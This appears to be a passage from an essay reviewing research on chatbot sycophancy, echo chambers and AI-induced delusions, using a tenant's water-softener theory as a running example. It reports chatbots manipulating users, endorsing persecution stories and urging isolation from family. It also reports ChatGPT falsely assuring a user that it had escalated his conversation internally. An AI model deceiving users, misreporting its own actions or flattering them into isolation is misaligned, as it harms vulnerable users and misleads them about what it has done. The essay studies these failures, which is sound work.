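When a chatbot claims a special connection with a user, it raises its own standing as an insider and often implies something about everyone else. In the codebook's example, a chatbot promises to keep repeating the user's truth "even if no one else listens". Seventeen of the 19 users received at least five such messages. But a chatbot can claim to understand a user better than their friends do without calling those friends dishonest, and telling a user that other people admire them does little to isolate them.

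Sixteen of the 19 users wrote at least five messages about feeling alone or misunderstood. The codebook gives an example that could have come from the tenant, "I feel like no doctor or anyone is listening to me." The code doesn't show whether the chatbot caused that feeling or the feeling led the user to the chatbot. It also misses isolated people who don't complain. The longest log contains 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 208 a day from the user and chatbot combined. Someone who writes that much to a chatbot probably has less time for other people, but a message count doesn't show what the user thinks of those people.

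The paper's clearest example of an echo chamber is in the researchers' short summary of one user's log. The user was discussing whether AI is sentient and brought the chatbot contrary articles and accounts from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed this evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in "danger" for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". It had discredited the outside evidence and given the user a reason to expect hostility from outsiders.

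Other summaries suggest that some users still wanted outside confirmation. Two of the users wanted to report their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions, and one decided to notify space agencies about a way of seeing into the future. People who write to a space agency still value its opinion, though they may come to distrust it if it doesn't answer.

Delusions are also a poor guide to ordinary mistakes. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so people with delusions tend to reject what outsiders tell them, whatever a chatbot does. Many participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and they agreed to share their logs because they, or their families, had come to see the conversations as harmful. A user who still trusted the chatbot above everyone else would have had no reason to volunteer. The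 logs therefore contain more severe harm than ordinary use does, but probably fewer such users.

### How two well-known cases ended

Chandra and colleagues discuss two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who differed in how far they were cut off from other people. Kashmir Hill told Torres's story in the New York Times in June 2025. ChatGPT advised him to have minimal interaction with other people, and he cut ties with friends and family. That is closer to what a cult does than anything the tenant's assistant has done. Torres eventually challenged the chatbot himself, and it replied that it had been manipulating him. He believed this too and kept talking to it, so he still trusted the chatbot even after he stopped believing one of its stories.

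Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the same newspaper that August that Brooks had spent three weeks developing his supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. His belief collapsed after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was very unlikely to be real. A single outside source was enough to change his mind, as one would expect in a bubble. His case fits the experiment in which people accepted a correction in a second conversation after a model had talked them into a conspiracy theory.

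But Gemini was an unusual outsider. It was another chatbot, Brooks had no quarrel with it, and it hadn't spent three weeks discussing the idea with him. He might have resisted the same verdict from a relative who had doubted him all along. Two cases that became newspaper stories can't establish how such episodes usually end.

### Enemies and verdicts in everyday conversations

In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software to group and summarise them so that nobody had to read the users' messages. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which includes the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs about reality. They found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

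In some of these conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution, using emphatic language such as "CONFIRMED". This is a more serious echo-chamber concern than ordinary flattery, because a user who believes such a story has identified certain people as enemies and has a reason to disregard whatever they say in their own defence. An assistant that confirms the story discredits these outsiders, even if the user named them first.

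In other cases, Claude judged people in the user's life, calling them "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told the user what to do about the relationship. If the assistant tells a user that their spouse is a narcissist, the user may hear the spouse's version of the next quarrel as further manipulation. The label may be correct, and distrusting an abusive spouse may be the safest thing to do. But nobody can tell from a summary of one side's account whether the label is correct.

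The figure of one in a thousand doesn't measure how often assistants discredit outsiders. It also covers grand claims about the user's spiritual identity, which need not involve an enemy. It probably leaves out many judgements of spouses and friends, since the researchers put moral judgements that users leave to the assistant in a separate category. The tenant's conversations would hardly count as severe, because they could widen a trust gap one agreement at a time, as in the calculation with five agreements, without any message looking alarming.

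Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more thumbs-up than the baseline. OpenAI used ratings of this kind as a reward in an update to GPT-4o that it later withdrew. Training on them may produce more persecution stories as well as more flattery. But a thumbs-up given straight after a reply may express relief or pleasure, and it doesn't show that the user now trusts other people less.

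Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They can't say why, but they mention that users may have come to trust AI more, which would fit the echo chamber view, or that different people may have been submitting ratings by the end.

The researchers could usually see only the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom records what a person believed or did afterwards. In some cases, though, they could see actual harm. Some users came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it, and one wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users regretted trusting the assistant too much, and their trust in it had already begun to fall.

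Neither this study nor the one by Moore and colleagues measured how much users trusted doctors, friends or newspapers before they started talking to an assistant and again some weeks later. Researchers could ask users, and a comparison group who had not used the assistant, to rate their trust in a list of named sources at both times. The list should include sources that had disagreed with the user and others that had not yet said anything on the subject. If users lost trust only in the sources that had disagreed with them, they would probably be judging sources by their own beliefs, as Henderson and Gebharter's model predicts. If the tenant also lost trust in doctors who had never heard of the water softener, the assistant would be doing something much closer to what Limbaugh did to the mainstream press.

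## What an assistant would have to do to correct its user

The assistant could have prevented most of the tenant's trouble in its first reply, but it agreed with the tenant's theory, mentioned only the fact that fit it, left out other causes of bad sleep, and told the tenant that they knew their own body best. A better first reply has to avoid these mistakes, and later replies have to deal with a tenant who pushes back or no longer trusts the doctor.

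### Picking evidence and admitting what is missing

The assistant should choose facts for their bearing on the question, whether or not they fit the user's view. The sodium in softened water is weak evidence for the water theory, because it would be there even if the water had no effect on sleep. In a good reply, the assistant would look for facts that could distinguish the possible causes: "The timing is a reason to suspect the softener, but a glass of softened water contains very little extra sodium. Do you sleep better after a day of drinking only bottled water? Did anything else change that month, such as your work, your coffee or the noise at night?"

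The assistant can ask all of these questions without assuming that the tenant is wrong. If it looked only for facts against the tenant's theory, it would also be choosing facts selectively. In the rule-discovery experiment, people did best when they saw examples chosen without regard to their guess.

Even a fair reply leaves most things out, and users can't allow for omissions they don't know about. The assistant can't list everything, but it can name the kinds of cause it hasn't covered: "I've only discussed the water because you asked about it. I haven't considered caffeine, alcohol, stress, noise or a sleep disorder, which are all common causes of bad sleep." If a stored profile records that the tenant blames the softener, the assistant should mention that too, since Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile made several models more agreeable. A general warning that assistants select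 their facts would help less, because it gives the tenant nothing specific to look into. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a factual sycophant still misled some users who knew how it worked.

The assistant should also say when its agreement adds no independent support: "You could be right, but everything I know about your sleep comes from you, so please don't count me as a second opinion." A permanent notice under every reply would be less informative, because it wouldn't tell the user which replies lack that support. If an assistant assesses half of all questions, gets 80% of those right and simply agrees on the rest, its agreement should raise an undecided tenant's confidence from 50% to 60%, with or without a permanent notice. If the assistant instead said which questions it had assessed, its agreement should raise the tenant's confidence to 80% on those and leave it at 50% on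 the others. An assistant may not know exactly how it reached an answer, but it can say whether it consulted anything besides the tenant's own account.

### Changing its mind for evidence

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the water is to blame at 10%, and the tenant replies that they are absolutely certain. They had already sounded certain and would probably say so again whether or not they were right, so the estimate should stay at 10%. Then the tenant reports sleeping much better during a fortnight with the softener off. If the assistant thinks this report is three times as likely when the water is to blame as when it isn't, its estimate should rise to 25%. It shouldn't rise much further, because people who expect to sleep better often do. The assistant might say, "You were already sure, so hearing it again doesn't change my view, but your better sleep with the softener off does.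 I now take the water more seriously, though I still think something else is more likely."

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge such changes of mind by the support available at the time. Good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer, and an unsupported claim is sometimes true. If the water turned out to be the cause, an assistant that had merely given in to the tenant would have been right by luck.

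A user's insistence is occasionally informative, for example when the user repeats a detail the assistant overlooked. It is also hard to say how much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves. Shapira and colleagues think that depends on the stakes and on the role people want the assistant to play.

If the assistant has already agreed too readily, it should take the agreement back openly. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a model of how false beliefs grow in conversations with chatbots, found that a chatbot's influence on its own later messages did more to sustain delusional content than the influence of user and chatbot on each other. If the assistant only changed its tone, the old agreement would remain in the conversation, where the tenant and the model could build on it. It should instead write something like, "Last week I said your theory made sense. I had only looked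 at sodium and hadn't asked about anything else, so please disregard that." This may not be enough, because the earlier messages are still there, but the tenant would at least know not to treat them as support for the theory.

### Judging outside sources one at a time

The tenant may answer that the doctor has already dismissed the theory and never listens. The assistant shouldn't accept this as a reason to ignore doctors, but it shouldn't defend all doctors either. It could say, "Ten minutes may have been too short, and you could ask whether your doctor considered the softener. But your doctor examined you, which I can't do, and one bad appointment tells you very little about other doctors. I'd give less weight to the website that sells water bracelets, because it makes money from people who believe the theory." Each judgement comes with a reason specific to that source, which the tenant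 can dispute.

Current models already do some of this. Shapira and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. In one test, the user backed one wrong answer and an outside source backed another. When the models changed their answers, they usually sided with the source if the prompt presented it as more trustworthy than the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. So a model might well give a doctor's letter more weight than the tenant's theory.

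But the assistant would have to see the letter. In another test, the user only reported that a lookup tool had returned a certain answer, and most models shifted their answers nearly as much as when they had called the tool themselves. A tenant who writes that the doctor "more or less admitted it was the water" might unintentionally mislead an assistant just as easily. The assistant should therefore ask what the doctor actually said or wrote.

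It should also send the tenant to people and records that they can check without its help. For example, it could suggest that the tenant's sister turn the softener off for three of the next six weeks without saying which, while the tenant writes down every morning how they slept. They would compare notes at the end. If the water makes no difference, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the tenant's three best weeks will be the three with the softener off. The test isn't perfect, because the tenant might guess from the taste of the tea, but its result doesn't depend on trusting the assistant. A diary can't detect a sleep disorder, so if the bad nights continue, the assistant should suggest another appointment.

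The referral has to be real. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT about his supposed discovery. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted OpenAI to know, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT falsely assured him it was. A phone number or a document would have been better, because he could have checked it himself.

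### Why contradiction is not correction

A company that worries about flattery might train its assistant to object more often. Suppose an assistant assesses half of all questions, with the same 80% accuracy as before, and objects to whatever the user says on the rest. Its agreement should raise an undecided tenant's confidence from 50% to 80%, but its objection should lower it only to 40%, rather than to 20% as it would if the assistant assessed every question. If the assistant objected to everything, the tenant's confidence should stay at 50%. The deferential assistant had the opposite problem, since its objections were informative but its agreement was worth little.

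Needless objections also reduce trust. As in the earlier calculation with the doctor, a tenant who is fairly sure of their theory will think less of a source that rejects it. An assistant that objects out of habit may have lost the tenant's confidence by the time it has a good reason to object. Such an assistant would also discourage the neighbour who correctly blamed her evening coffee.

People often correct their friends without contradicting them. Osler says that a human confidant might have expressed concern about the plan to kill the Queen, asked probing questions, suggested other ways of seeing things, or simply looked alarmed. An assistant can't look alarmed, but it can ask questions. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 94 university students. Those who used a chatbot that asked Socratic questions got higher marks for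 their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. But students doing a project want to improve it, while the tenant may only want to hear that they are right.

### Paternalism and contested questions

Some people will object that adults are entitled to their own theories about water and didn't ask an assistant to improve their thinking. Nguyen gives this objection some support, because he holds people in an epistemic bubble responsible for failing to look at other sources, a failure he calls laziness. But the tenant believes they have looked, because they asked the assistant and it agreed. Telling them what the reply left out lets them meet that responsibility. They can still reject the advice, and the assistant can still write a firm letter to the landlord if they want one, provided the letter doesn't present the medical claim as established.

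Paternalism is more of a worry when the correction is hidden. A commenter on *AI Induced Psychosis*, an investigation published on the forum LessWrong, objects to training a model to lead people to its own beliefs without their noticing the disagreement, as some therapists do, and would rather it disagreed openly. Socratic questions can also be covert steering if the assistant already has an answer in mind. The assistant can avoid this by explaining why it asks, so that the tenant can argue back: "I'm asking about coffee because I think it's a likelier cause than the water."

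Some questions have no agreed answer for an assistant to steer its user towards. Ghosh and colleagues cite research finding that most of the larger models leaned slightly to the left on average, though the same model could lean different ways on different issues. If such models "corrected" people's politics, they would push many users in the same direction. When the tenant says that landlords owe their tenants a say in building works, the assistant should present the best arguments on both sides and correct only factual errors, such as a mistake about what the lease allows.

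An assistant can admit that it has heard only one side, or that its agreement adds nothing, without knowing the right answer. These admissions are therefore especially useful on Nguyen's cognitive islands. For example, an assistant that can't tell whether a spouse's remark was malicious can still say that it hasn't heard from the spouse.

### Nguyen on escaping an echo chamber

Most of these replies assume that the tenant would still listen to a doctor or a sister. People in an echo chamber distrust outsiders, and Nguyen asks how somebody could get out of one. He imagines a teenager whose parents, relatives and teachers all belong to an echo chamber. The teenager is curious and hard-working, seeks out new sources and checks them against what they already believe. But those beliefs came from the echo chamber, so honest checking makes them trust outsiders less and less. Telling the teenager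 to think critically wouldn't help, because they already do.

The problem is the order in which the evidence arrived. If the teenager had met the wider world first, they would probably have found the echo chamber's teachings suspicious. As Kelly argued, that order shouldn't affect what it is reasonable to believe. Nguyen's remedy is a "social epistemic reboot", which means suspending all one's beliefs at once, especially those about whom to trust, and starting again. Re-examining them one at a time wouldn't work, because the person would judge each belief by the ones they hadn't yet questioned, and so would keep it. Nguyen adapts the idea from Descartes, who set out to discard his beliefs and readmit only what was certain. Nguyen thinks nobody can live like that, because almost all knowledge depends on other people, so the person who reboots should begin by tentatively trusting every source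 equally.

Nguyen admits that this may be psychologically impossible, and that members of an echo chamber rarely see a reason to try. But he thinks it has happened. Derek Black grew up with a neo-Nazi father who was preparing Black to lead the movement, and became a star of white nationalist radio as a teenager. After leaving the movement, Black spent years catching up on everything from rap to Arabic literature to the mainstream news, with a general attitude of trust.

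A friendship started the change. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited Black to his Shabbat dinners. He was consistently kind and slowly won Black's trust. Nguyen concludes that people escape echo chambers by repairing their trust in outsiders, and that facts from sources they distrust won't free them. He leaves open how anyone could build such trust reliably, and a single friendship is too little evidence to settle that question.

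An assistant can help with a reboot only on a small scale. It might ask, "Suppose you had talked to your doctor about coffee a month before the softener arrived. How likely would the water theory seem to you now?" This question tests whether the tenant believes the theory mainly because it came first. It might work on one belief about sleep, but Nguyen argues that re-examining beliefs one at a time fails in a real echo chamber. The assistant couldn't supervise a complete reboot, because the user would have to suspend their trust in it along with everything else.

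Showing goodwill convincingly is harder for an assistant than it looks. Assistants are patient, and according to *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*, the debunking model made believers feel heard. But an assistant is pleasant to everyone, so a user learns very little from being treated kindly by one. Stevenson's kindness was real evidence about outsiders because Black had good reason to expect hostility from a Jewish student. Stevenson also belonged to the world that Black had learned to distrust, so trusting him meant trusting part of that world. A user may come to trust an assistant without trusting any other outside source.

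In an echo chamber of one user and an assistant, however, the assistant is the insider. It already has the trust that Stevenson had to earn over many dinners, and it can use that trust to speak up for outsiders. It could help the tenant prepare for a second appointment, or write a friendly message to a sister they have been avoiding. If the assistant has manipulated the user, admitting it may achieve little on its own. Eugene Torres kept using ChatGPT even after it confessed to manipulating him.

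### What instructions and training achieve

In 2025, assistants seldom did any of this with deluded users. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models in 16 simulated 12-turn conversations in which a user's delusion developed. All eight tended to sustain the delusion, and they offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one.

Later results vary widely by product. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn user who believed that reality was a computer simulation. 404 Media reports that the team based its prompts on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar cases. Grok and Gemini did worst, and Claude and the newest GPT model tested did best. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User To Test Chatbot Safety*, the safer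 models became more cautious as the conversations went on. A long conversation therefore doesn't have to make an assistant more agreeable, although the study used only one invented user and companies have released newer models since.

Telling an assistant to be honest is the simplest remedy, but the effect may not last. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried several instructions on Claude Haiku 5.5 and, less often, on other models. When told to be honest, or that its replies had made the user more confident, a model pushed back openly. A few turns later, once the simulated user had returned to the original subject, it was agreeing again. Yet the model criticised the same claims correctly when Luthra presented them in isolation, so it didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects, but hasn't tested, that a brief correction can't outweigh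 all the agreement earlier in the conversation, which would fit *The Dynamics of Delusion*. The experiments were small, but they suggest that a user who asks for honesty once shouldn't rely on getting it for the rest of the conversation.

Constant reminders may work better. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of long simulated conversations, gave the model a score at each turn for how delusional the language had become, which reduced or even reversed the escalation. The score measures language rather than anyone's beliefs. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that developers test models for delusional spirals and perhaps add filters that flag harmful conversations, though they accept that privacy concerns could be an obstacle (Stanford University, 2026). Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so some of the technology exists. But a filter for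 delusions would probably miss the tenant's theory, which is an ordinary mistake.

A model may become less sycophantic simply by becoming more stubborn. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models adopted an answer when it came from the user and when it came from a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the cases, the suggested answer was correct and the model had been wrong.

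| Model | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus would look far better than Sonnet on an ordinary sycophancy test, but it resisted a textbook almost as firmly as it resisted a user with no evidence. Part of the difference between the models may come from how sure each was of its first answer, which would be a good reason to keep it. But that can't explain why the same model became less willing to follow both the user and credible sources when the researchers told it not to be sycophantic, an instruction that mentioned only the user. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

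The researchers then looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each of these models has billions. The researchers chose 1,000 weights that supported giving in to users but weren't among the most important for ordinary answers, and set them to zero. The models then gave in less often, even to kinds of pressure that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights, and their other abilities remained largely intact. But they also accepted fewer corrections from credible sources when their first answer was wrong.

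When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from credible sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights, so training might be able to reduce one and spare the other, though Shapira and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem. They also found no consistent sign that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or social sycophancy, so a model trained not to defer to the tenant's theory about the water may still take the tenant's side against the landlord.

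Their work also suggests where a remedy might start. They told models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would, and the user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. Hiding the reply from the user is therefore unlikely to help, though hiding the user's opinion from the model might. A developer could have the model assess the question in a separate conversation that contains the tenant's observations but not their theory, then bring the result back. Luthra's finding that models can criticise claims in isolation supports this. Observations and theory are hard to separate, though, because a statement like "I've slept badly since the softener arrived" reports an observation and also suggests a cause.

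### What a developer's guidelines require

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Under one of its principles, "Seek the truth together", OpenAI compares the model to "a high-integrity human assistant". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports that, under the Model Spec, models should join users in searching for the truth on sensitive topics and take clear positions on matters such as disinformation. An assistant that followed this would not have stopped at telling the tenant that the theory made sense.

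The same document ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI first, then developers who build products on its models, then users. Most of its guidelines are defaults that developers and users can override. This partly answers the charge of paternalism, since a tenant who wants only sympathy can ask for it. But the people who switch off correction may be the ones who most need it, and a company could switch it off in a companion app without telling its customers. It would be reasonable to let users choose a gentler tone while still requiring the assistant to tell them when its agreement is not an independent opinion.

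Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow it. OpenAI first released the Model Spec in May 2024, almost a year before the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy. Users' liking for agreement also gives companies a reason to relax such rules, though people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the sycophantic replies only 9% higher, a difference that a company could probably accept.

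### Several voices in one window

Ghosh and colleagues think the single friendly voice is part of the problem, because people have little reason to question one polished answer. They propose showing several "personas" side by side. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, who offer competing views without merging them into one answer. The idea comes partly from multiplayer games, in which each role sees only part of the battle. They also note that games in which a player controls a group of characters usually have three to five active voices at once. For the tenant, the Optimist might suggest a test with the softener off while the Skeptic asks about coffee.

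This would make it harder to leave out the other causes of bad sleep, but it wouldn't give the tenant four independent opinions, because the personas usually share one underlying model and may share its memory of the conversation. If all four blamed the water because the tenant had, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one reply, by the rule Barnett proposed for predictable agreement. Their disagreements may also be narrower than they look. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which models simulated the positions of 277 professional philosophers and produced consensus on subjects where the real philosophers disagree widely.

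In an experiment by Song and colleagues, groups of AI agents changed people's opinions on subjects such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Ghosh and colleagues, who describe the experiment, take this as a sign that using several agents can widen people's views, but warn that an unbalanced group could increase the pressure to conform. A tenant who hid the Skeptic, as some versions of the design would allow, would be left with only flatterers. The opposite mistake is to stage a debate when the evidence is one-sided, which could make a weak theory look respectable. The proposal is still closer to a hypothesis than a remedy, and Ghosh and colleagues are calling for studies with real users.

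### When the corrector is the only trusted source

An assistant that corrects people well will earn their trust. Under the starting assumptions used in the doctor calculations, a tenant who checks five of its corrections and finds them all right should be 95% sure that it is a good judge. This trust is deserved, unlike the trust that flattery produces. Even if the tenant comes to trust the assistant much more than other sources, this is not an echo chamber by Nguyen's definition unless those sources have also been discredited.

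But such trust can spread to subjects where nobody has checked the assistant's answers. Ghosh and colleagues mention people who notice a model's mistakes in their own field but still trust it in others. The tenant might likewise go from trusting well-tested advice about sodium to trusting untested advice about their marriage. The assistant can also change while the user's trust stays the same. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, people who had found the earlier version reliable had no obvious reason to treat the new one differently.

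The assistant can reduce this danger by passing the tenant's trust on to other sources. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's idea that people often trust experts through a chain. They trust engineers because the engineers' machines work, and physicists because the engineers rely on them. In the same way, an assistant can tell the tenant whom it relies on: "The figure for sodium comes from your water company's report, and your pharmacist can tell you whether it matters. If either of them contradicts me, I would believe them over me on this." A tenant who follows such advice a few times will have found some reliable sources that don't depend on the assistant.

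The assistant can also leave some of the thinking to the user. In the month-long study by Rani and colleagues, people became less accurate on their own even though their assistant usually corrected them well. Ghosh and colleagues describe a system that makes users commit to a position before it shows them counterarguments, so that they think first. The assistant could begin by asking the tenant, "How would you find out whether it's the water?" Some people would find that irritating at two in the morning, so it might be kinder to wait until later in the morning to ask.
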